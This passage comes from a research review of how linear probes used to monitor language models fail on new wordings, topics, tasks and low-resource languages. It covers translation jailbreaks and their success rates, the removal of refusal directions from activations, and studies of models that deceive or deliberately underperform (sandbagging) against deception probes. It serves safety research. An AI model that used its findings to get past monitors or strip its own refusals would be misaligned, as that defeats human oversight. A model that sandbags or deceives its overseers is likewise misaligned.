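These collections differ in topic and form as well as wording. A probe might be detecting whether a prompt is a question or a command, since ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. This is only a guess, but a probe that flagged questions would miss nearly everything in AdvBench.

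Wang and colleagues tested for surface cues more directly by having GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts, but at most 17% after GPT-4o paraphrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use words such as "kill" in harmless ways. The probes were evidently responding to sentence patterns and vocabulary.

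A simpler experiment in the same paper is less conclusive. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. A probe could therefore separate them using words alone, but this result doesn't show whether it did.

The experiments with cleaned prompts measure false alarms, so they don't show how many harmful requests a probe would miss after paraphrasing. Wang and colleagues could test this by paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way. Their main results come from the last token at the last layer, and McKenzie and colleagues found that using only the last token works badly. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so some of the harmful prompts that the probes missed may still have scored higher than most harmless ones.

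*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) suggests that ranking degrades less, at least with more varied training data. The researchers trained probes on all but one of nine collections of malicious prompts and tested them on the one left out. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.81 for HarmBench and 0.98 for AdvBench. They then added a question to the end of each prompt, so that the model would have to evaluate the request before the probe read its activations. A question about intent raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 for HarmBench and from 0.80 to 0.91 for deepset, another of the collections.

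The added question helped much less on Qwen, where the probes started out better. The choice of question also matters, as one version, labelled "reflect", lowered the AUROC on Llama from 0.83 to 0.63 for the mosscap collection. When a question does help, the model must have had information about the request that the probe couldn't use at its original position. In that case, the original weakness could have a cause other than a separate direction or a missing concept.

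#### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Wang and colleagues changed the wording while removing the harm. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in a similar form. Schwarz trained a difference-of-means probe on requests in separate collections, then applied it to the pairs without retraining.

Balani and Panda cite an AUROC range of 0.590 to 0.690 from an earlier version of the study. That range covers 163 pairs and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The revised version has a new main set of 70 pairs and reports results for the same three models and two larger ones. The thresholds are set to catch 95% of harmful requests from the original collections.

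| Model | AUROC on separate collections | AUROC on matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
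| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The AUROC also fell on three other sets of pairs, by 0.165 to 0.344, so the loss is consistent, though its size depends on the pairs. The two larger models had the smallest losses on the main set, but five models are too few to establish that model size affects the loss.

These probes missed few harmful requests, but they also flagged most harmless requests on the same topics. Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher, so the score contained some information about harm. But the topic seems to shift the scores of both requests, much as a change of language can. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about medicines score 8 and 6, while those about locks score 5 and 3. Each pair is in the right order, but the harmless request about medicines scores higher than the harmful one about locks, so no single threshold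 separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Even when Schwarz chose thresholds using other matched pairs, the probes misclassified 23% to 33% of requests.

Other probes trained on the same collections made the opposite mistake and missed many harmful requests. Logistic regression raised the AUROC on the pairs to between 0.799 and 0.893. At their own thresholds, the logistic and non-linear probes flagged no more than 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. So whether a change in wording leads to false alarms or missed attacks can depend on how developers fit the probe, even with the same model and training data.

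Text-only classifiers that used words or short runs of letters failed similarly, with AUROC falling from at least 0.976 on the original collections to between 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. The original collections were evidently easy to separate by wording, so a probe trained on them could do well without learning to distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic.

The models' activations seem to contain more information than these probes used. Schwarz tried two methods that adjust for how activations normally vary within each class. Both used a more varied reference collection, with 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Without training on the pairs, the new probes achieved an AUROC of at least 0.943. With thresholds from the reference collection, they caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of harmless ones. On the other sets of pairs, they caught 56%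 to 91% of harmful requests. The new probes differed from the earlier ones in training data, method and how they combined tokens, so the results don't show which change helped most.

Training directly on the pairs raised the AUROC to at least 0.980, but this result is harder to interpret because the pairs still contained surface cues. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 after the same kind of training. In the earlier version, classifiers trained on pairs flagged 80% to 100% of XSTest prompts when set to catch 95% of harmful requests in the pairs. They had probably learned something specific to how Schwarz made the pairs.

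The matching was imperfect too. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz checked and labelled them without a second human reviewer. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as having the same form. Removing the pairs with disputed labels made little difference to the results.

#### Why XSTest gives such different results

Schwarz's difference-of-means probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for separating harmful prompts from safe XSTest prompts in six versions of small Qwen models.

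The choice of harmful prompts may explain much of this. According to Schwarz, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* compares XSTest with AdvBench. These collections differ in form and source as well as harm, so a probe could separate them without distinguishing a dangerous use of "kill" from a harmless one. XSTest is a much harder test when its safe prompts are paired with the unsafe prompts that resemble them. But Balani and Panda's English probe did almost perfectly on it after training on XSTest, so a probe can distinguish such similar prompts if it has been trained on examples like them.

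A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B reached an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 65.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Fitting the probe with a different method raised recall to 83.4%.

#### Changing the characters

Schwarz also inserted extra spaces or underscores into requests for Qwen2.5 32B. The model could still nearly always pick out the harmful request in a pair, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. About a third of the harmful requests that the probe had originally flagged and the model identified correctly both times now scored below the threshold.

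The model seems to recognise harm that the probe misses, but the comparison was not quite fair because the probe read only 64 tokens while the model read the whole text. The extra characters made every request longer than 64 tokens. The result also depended on how the probe combined the tokens. A probe that read the full request might have missed fewer harmful requests.

### Setting

A change of setting can alter the task itself. A probe trained to recognise false statements about cities might have to detect wrong answers in a biology test, and one trained on role-play might have to monitor an agent that conceals insider trading. In these cases it is less clear that the concept stays the same.

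#### Truth in different tasks

Early results were fairly encouraging. In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight ways of building truth probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets and ten layers. The study measured how much accuracy a probe retained on a new dataset:

recovered accuracy = accuracy of the transferred probe / accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset

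Among probes from the middle layers onwards, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. The best, a difference-of-means probe, recovered 92.8% on average. Most of the successful probes also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, than simply choosing likely-sounding statements would.

But recovering 80% of the best probe's accuracy is a modest standard. If the best probe trained on a dataset has 90% accuracy, a transferred probe needs only 72%, and random guessing between two answers would recover 56% of the best probe's accuracy. The datasets came from three earlier papers and clustered by paper in the transfer results. Datasets from the same paper had similar prompt templates, so format may have affected transfer. In the comments, a researcher who worked on one of those papers said that truth probes seemed to generalise better in larger Llama-2 models.

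*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained to recognise correct answers in one task had directions almost at right angles to those for other tasks. Probes trained on every task except the target still did badly on the target task. The best probe the researchers could build by combining the directions from six other tasks did about as badly.

This failure is stronger evidence for separate directions than the angles alone. If all the tasks shared a direction and each also had its own surface cues, training on many tasks should have reduced the cues' influence and left the shared direction. But the activations also formed a separate cluster for each task, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers was small compared with the distance between clusters, so some of the loss could come from scores shifting between tasks.

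*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison, using five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compared directions for correctness derived from ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Biology are both multiple-choice science tests, so differences in format are unlikely to fully explain the low cosines. Noise in the directions could explain some of the effect, as it could for the angles between languages that Ifebi and colleagues measured.

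#### When the model loses track of the truth

The model itself may also become less able to tell true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models by adding typos or stray punctuation to statements, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so poor performance could not come from a probe failing to transfer between versions.

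On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. The AUROC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, as measured by the probability the model assigned to them. The model's own answers about whether each statement was true also became less accurate. This suggests that the model computes the concept only weakly for these variants, which more training data for the probe would not fix.

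Translation lowered the AUROC more than the measure of unfamiliarity would predict. The translation system, or typos that made statements hard for anyone to understand, could have caused some of the decline in performance. The results also concern factual knowledge, and a model might recognise a harmful request despite spelling mistakes that stop it recalling a date.

By contrast, negation hardly changed the AUROC when Haller and colleagues trained non-linear probes on negated statements. In earlier research they mention, truth probes had failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. That failure therefore seems to come from what the probes had learned, since the model still separated true statements from false ones.

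The evidence on model size is contradictory. Haller and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost separability fastest, whereas the Llama-2 results above showed better transfer in larger models. The two studies measure different things, because only one retrains the probe for each variant. Neither supports the idea that the problem will disappear as models grow.

#### Deception in different situations

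Several studies have found that probes can detect deception or misbehaviour outside their training setting. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, the safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using either instructions to be honest or deceptive, or answers to simple role-play scenarios. It then tested them on more realistic cases, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging).

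The simple yes-or-no probes that Anthropic built for models with hidden triggers worked across several base models and triggers. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected sabotage by AI agents better than text monitors did in BashArena, one of two test environments, when compared on the steps both had scored. The researchers used the test data to choose the thresholds for the published recall figures, so recall could be lower with a threshold fixed in advance.

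A 2026 test on smaller models had very different results. A researcher took three of Apollo's datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and trained a probe on each one in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Within a dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across datasets, it was only 0.468. Probes trained on role-play did especially badly on sandbagging:

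| Model | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance. At 0.157, a randomly chosen deceptive response has only a 15.7% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen honest one, so a monitor using this probe would mostly flag honest responses before deceptive ones. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.843, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that, and the reversed probe would fail on role-play.

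Completely separate directions should usually give an AUROC near 0.5, so such low values suggest that the probe was using a feature that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. A surface cue could produce this result even if the model had a single direction for deception. Suppose an activation has one number for deception and one for a cue. In role-play, deceptive responses have the activation (1, 2) and honest ones (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe has weights (1, 2). If deceptive sandbagging responses have the activation (1, 0) and honest ones (0, 1), the probe gives the honest responses a higher score (2 versus 1) because it weights the cue more heavily than deception.

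The datasets contain several cues that the probes could have used. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses are structured answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging data, the benchmark a question came from is enough on its own to give an AUROC of 0.946, since nearly all the deceptive answers are to questions from one benchmark and nearly all the honest ones are to questions from another. Even the probe on the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of at least 0.99 within this dataset, which also suggests an easy shortcut. The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all given the same responses, written by Apollo's 70-billion-parameter model.

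The choice of tokens had a large effect too. In a later experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, the same researcher trained and tested probes on the average of the last four tokens instead of the whole response. This raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.221 to 0.577. Replacing each sandbagging response with a short fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer raised the whole-response result to 0.428 but lowered the four-token result to 0.385. Much of the reversal therefore came from text around the answers, but the experiment doesn't show which part. It also isn't a direct test of Apollo's probes, which weren't applied to the reasoning before the answers and were used on a much larger model.

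Probes can give different results for two models with the same kind of deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators had to work out which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Deception probes gave consistently high scores to one sandbagging model, Cedar, and lower scores when its prompt contained a password that made it perform properly. But in games of noughts and crosses, the probes tended to score Cedar's correct moves as more deceptive than its deliberate blunders. For a second sandbagging model, Oak, the scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to base their predictions on them, even for Cedar.

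## What do jailbreaks in low-resource languages show about monitors?

A jailbreak in a low-resource language shows that the model did not refuse a harmful request, but not whether the model represented the request as harmful or whether a probe would have caught it. Several studies suggest that models often represent requests as harmful even when they go on to answer them, which would give a probe a signal to detect. But the signal can be much weaker than in English, so a probe whose threshold was chosen on English text could miss it.

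### From GPT-4 to current models

In the best-known study, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate and gave them to GPT-4. Human annotators then sorted the answers by whether the model engaged with the request, refused it or did neither.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
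|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The study's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests for which the attack worked in at least one of four low-resource languages. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is based on four attempts per request, compared with one in English. Measured the same way, the success rate was 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones, so the extra attempts explain only a small part of the gap between low-resource languages and English.

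GPT-4 sometimes gave unclear answers, in which it produced nonsense, translated the request into English, or misread it, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play. If Yong and colleagues had counted every answer except a refusal as successful, the success rate for Hmong would have been 95% instead of 29%.

By 2026, translation alone was much less effective against commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. When each request was a single message, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Only 47 prompts passed the researchers' check on translation quality, so those rates amount to about eight and six requests. The models were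 also well behind the newest ones when the study appeared.

In longer conversations, jailbreaks succeeded less often in the low-resource languages than in English. The average rate of harmful answers was 72.7% in English, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa. The conversations came from a collection of successful English jailbreaks, which favours English. Attacks in Zulu and Xhosa also got more irrelevant or meaningless answers, and Marx and Dunaiski think poor translation made the attacks less effective. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the rate in Zulu rose to 61.7%. But human testers raised the English rate by more, to 88.1%, so much of the improvement may have come from testers adapting to the model's answers.

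Evidence on more recent models is limited. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents with tools. Attacks did not consistently succeed more often in lower-resource languages, including Urdu and Telugu. However, another language model carried out the attacks, and if it was less persuasive in Telugu, that could have hidden a weakness in the agents.

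In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used professional translations into Mexican Spanish. For text prompts, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 11.6% in English and 12.3% in Spanish, while on GPT-5 it was 17.7% in English and 10.5% in Spanish. Spanish is a high-resource language, so these results don't establish how attack success would change in Zulu or Amharic.

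Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% for single harmful requests, pooled over seven languages. None of the seven is low-resource, and a pooled rate can hide a much lower rate in one language. With equal numbers of prompts per language, one language's rate could be as low as 63% if the other six were at 100%. Anthropic also ran these tests without its production safeguards, including its real-time probes, so the results don't show what those probes would catch.

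The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still lists low-resource-language jailbreaks as a distinct failure pattern in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Smaller open models remain vulnerable. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of harmful requests in the highest-resource languages and nearly 80% in the lowest-resource ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96% of harmful requests in Swahili. These figures count every coherent response that was not a refusal, so they probably include some in which the model misunderstood the request.

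### What a jailbreak leaves open

To refuse harmful requests selectively, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then refuse it for that reason, while a probe only needs the model to recognise the harm.

Suppose a harmful request has a harm score of 5 in English and 3 in Swahili, and the model refuses only requests that score above 4, so it answers the Swahili one. A probe with a threshold of 2 would catch the Swahili request, but one with a threshold of 4.5 would miss it. If the Swahili score were 0, the same as for harmless text, the user would see the same jailbreak, but no probe threshold could separate the request from harmless text.

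Ifebi and colleagues build on work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. In some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal was present but the refusal signal was not. A probe that reads only the later tokens might therefore track refusal more closely than the model's representation of harmfulness.

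Harmful requests can be detectable from a model's activations even when the model doesn't refuse them. In Swahili, for example, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost every harmful request, yet probes trained in Swahili separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Ifebi and colleagues call this "subthreshold activation", meaning that the harm signal is present but too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests could be separated well in languages where models seldom refused.

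But a probe's success doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm, because the probe may rely on individual words that the model never uses to judge the request. Balani and Panda's weaker results with hard negatives make this a serious possibility.

The model's answer can also indicate whether it understood the request. Oppong and colleagues describe a case in which Mistral-7B answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The model must have understood what the user wanted, though it may not have represented the request as harmful. An answer based on a misreading of the request suggests that the activations contain little for a probe to find, but it is also less likely to help an attacker. The most dangerous jailbreaks should therefore be those in which the activations contain the most information about the request.

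Refusal rates can be hard to measure in these languages. Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce any of several standard refusal phrases, a method that can miss refusals worded differently. The average was about 1%, and they concluded that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. Aziz and colleagues used complete answers and found a refusal rate of 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili.

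### One refusal direction for many languages

The idea of a refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Its authors calculated a difference-of-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions, then changed the model's activations in two ways:

removing the direction: x′ = x − (x·r)r

adding the direction: x′ = x + αr

Here x is an activation, r is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the change. Chat models normally refused nearly all harmful requests, but they answered them after the researchers removed the direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

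Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, repeated this in 14 languages. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested probes on new collections of prompts.) Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased the share of harmful requests that models answered in the other 13 languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, typically raising that share to about 90% or more.

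The results were weakest for Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Gemma-2-9B already answered 57% of harmful Yoruba requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the direction lowered the rate from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

These results are good evidence that many languages share a late stage in which the model produces a refusal, but weaker evidence that the model recognizes harm in those languages. If adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions too, a refusal produced this way shows only that the model can refuse in that language. Removing the direction is more informative because it can only have an effect where the model was already refusing. If the model refused selectively, it must have had some information that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues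 describe their analysis as "downstream" of identifying harm.

They suggest that jailbreaks succeed because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance to others of its own class (a) with its average distance to those of the other class (b):

silhouette score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

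A score near 1 means that the classes form tight, distant clusters, while a score near 0 means that they overlap. The table compares the average scores with the share of harmful requests that each model answered:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B answered | Score | Qwen2.5-7B answered | Score | Gemma-2-9B answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
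| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Separation is best in English, but differences in separation could explain the Yoruba jailbreaks only in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German, although the models answered far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues say the Yoruba score is moderate because the harmful prompts form a compact cluster. A low score also doesn't rule out a good linear probe, because the score depends on distances in every direction and the probe needs separation along only one.

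### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Testing a claim of universality requires more than one low-resource language. Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* adds Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The unmodified model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Such high starting rates make it difficult to compare the effects of removing a direction. Removing the English direction raised the rate by 75.1 percentage points in Belarusian but only 9.8 in Bashkir. The Bashkir rate, however, could not have risen by more than 12.1 points. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the actual rise by the largest possible one:

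Δ = (rate after removal − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

For Bashkir, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81, so removing the English direction eliminated about four fifths of the remaining refusals. A Δ of 1 means that it eliminated all of them, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that the model refused more often. These are the values for every combination, calculated from the published rates where the paper doesn't state them:

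| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction evidently controls most of the few refusals that remain in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from those two languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That conclusion is mostly right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

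The correction also magnifies noise when few refusals remain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate in Bashkir after removing the Belarusian direction runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, which corresponds to a Δ between −0.08 and 0.35, so the effect of 0.13 could be due to chance. This range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty in the starting rate.

Adding the English direction avoids the ceiling because many answers could still become refusals. The share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the direction removed just over half of the harmful answers, as in the Yoruba test on Gemma-2-9B.

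Even so, the model may recognise harm in Bashkir and Tajik. A direction calculated from harmful and harmless prompts can control refusals only if it includes whatever makes the model refuse. In a language where the model rarely refuses, that direction may contain information about harm but little about refusal. A probe could then use it to detect harm even though it has almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

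The choice of layer may also matter. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (cosine −0.01). The Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. A probe that reads only one layer, chosen for English, might therefore miss a signal that is stronger at another layer. These results come from one 14-billion-parameter model and machine translations that no native speaker checked.

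### Where one model registers harm and where it refuses

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for recognition and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

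Halfway through the network, the model represented harm in nearly the same direction in every language. At layer 11, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, and those had a similarity of about 0.95 with one another. The prompt's language was also harder to identify from the activations at layer 11, where a classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% at layer 1 and 96% at layer 18. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

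The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, though. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts had a length of 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 in English. By Oppong and colleagues' measure, the Indian languages retain 53% to 60% of the English direction (0.90 × 22 / 37.4 to 0.90 × 25 / 37.4). If harmless prompts scored the same in every language, the average harmful prompt in an Indian language would barely exceed a threshold midway between the two English averages. A probe with that threshold could miss many harmful requests even though the directions are nearly identical.

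Refusal appeared later than harm and in a different direction. Kompella and Mahajan compared activations from refusals and other answers at the point where the model gave its verdict. The difference between these activations grew much larger towards the end of the network, and its cosine with the harm direction was at most 0.10 at every layer. The choice of tokens may explain part of the angle, because the researchers measured harm in the prompt and refusal in the answer.

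A further experiment tested whether the harm direction affects refusals. The effect of adding it once at layer 10 faded within about two layers. Adding it again for each new token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made the model refuse about 13% of those harmful requests.

Both kinds of request received the same push, so the difference between 65% and 4% means the harmful ones must already have been closer to a refusal. The model therefore had some information about the harm even when it complied. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. That may be too strong, because strengthening the harm signal restored many refusals, as we would expect if the original signal had been present but too weak.

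The late layers also seem to handle harm separately in each language. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose activity was most closely related to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but no more than two at layer 18. The harm features that Upadhyaya and Sikdar found in Llama and Gemma showed a similar pattern. This gives developers a reason to try middle layers for a multilingual probe, even if a late layer does slightly better in English.

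A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern of shared and separate experts. It answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% of those in English. But Qwen3-30B-A3B doesn't write out its reasoning, so the evidence about adding the harm direction at each token comes from Sarvam-30B alone. Sarvam AI built Sarvam-30B specifically for these languages, so a shared harm direction is more likely in them than in a language that barely appears in a model's training data.

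### When a jailbreak is evidence about a probe

Whether a jailbreak says anything about a probe depends on what researchers measured alongside it.

| Evidence besides the jailbreak | What it suggests about a probe |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing either way |
| The probe scored the same request below its threshold | This probe misses the request, for a reason still to be found |
| Probes trained in that language also fail, at several layers and token positions | Any linear probe may be blind to harm in that language |
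| A probe trained in that language works on hard negatives | The activations contain a usable signal, though an English probe may still miss it |
| The probe scored the same request above its threshold | The probe catches what the model failed to refuse |

The attacks on GPT-4 and the later commercial models belong in the first row because those studies recorded only the models' answers. They are still useful to developers of monitors because they show in which languages a probe couldn't rely on the model's refusals as a second defence. Neither a high nor a low jailbreak rate shows whether a probe would work. For example, a model could refuse a Swahili request because of a signal that an English-trained probe doesn't detect.

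Yoruba and Zulu match the third row most closely. In both languages, Ifebi and colleagues' probes performed near chance in late layers, and Llama-3.1-8B answered almost every harmful request. Earlier layers may still contain a signal. Swahili is closer to the fourth row, although the probes trained in Swahili have not yet been tested on prompts as hard as those in XSTest.

To place a language in the second or last row, developers need the probe's score and the model's answer for the same requests, so that they can calculate recall separately for the requests the model answered. In Sarvam-30B, refused requests scored up to 0.95 standard deviations higher along the harm direction than answered ones. If this also holds among harmful requests alone, successful jailbreaks will tend to have low probe scores too. A probe that catches 80% of all harmful requests in a language could then catch a far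 smaller share of the ones the model answers.

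## Can a probe be trained or recalibrated to cover more variants?

Developers can often extend a probe to variants they know about, as long as the model represents the concept in those variants. Covering a variant they have no examples of is much harder. Which fix works depends on why the probe missed the variant.

| Repair | Reason for a miss that it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Shared direction with lower scores | Text in each variant to set the threshold |
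| Several directions | Directions that only partly overlap | Labelled examples in several variants |
| Broader training data | Separate directions, surface cues | Labelled examples of each variant |
| One probe per variant | Separate directions | More false alarms, or lower recall |
| Another layer | Directions that are closer together at another depth | Comparing layers on several variants |
| Training for invariance | Surface cues, weight on variant-specific units | Labels for the variant as well as the concept |

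None of these helps if the model never computes the concept for the variant.

### Moving the threshold

Aziz and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to choose a better threshold in a low-resource language. They scored b harmful and b harmless prompts in that language along the direction learned from high-resource languages. They then chose the threshold with the highest F1 on those examples:

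F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of harmful prompts flagged, FP the number of harmless prompts flagged, and FN the number of harmful prompts missed. The researchers kept this threshold fixed for the test prompts and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. The threshold from high-resource languages worked especially poorly for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and one or two examples of each class often improved F1.

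A monitor needs a stricter threshold than this procedure provides. A threshold can score well on F1 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and still have a false positive rate that is unworkable when nearly all traffic is harmless. A few examples also can't establish a low false positive rate. If a developer sets the threshold just above the highest of n harmless scores, a new harmless prompt has on average a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. That chance is 33% with two harmless examples and 1% with 99.

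Changing a probe's threshold doesn't change how it ranks prompts, so recalibration can't fix a probe that ranks them poorly. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.561 on hard negatives in Amharic. If scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 2% of harmful ones. Catching 90% of harmful prompts would mean flagging about 86% of harmless ones.

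Balani and Panda therefore argue that the threshold reset may have relied on a weak residual signal, which was enough only because the harmless prompts were easy to distinguish from harmful ones. Their Amharic result supports this, but the Swahili result is less clear, with an AUROC of 0.786 on hard negatives. Neither study tested a recalibrated threshold on hard negatives, a test that would show how much of the improvement remains.

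Each language may also need more than one threshold. On IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages, most of the errors that Aziz and colleagues' classifiers still made involved privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. These prompts contain fewer obviously dangerous words than requests about weapons, so the best threshold for them may be different.

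### Several directions instead of one

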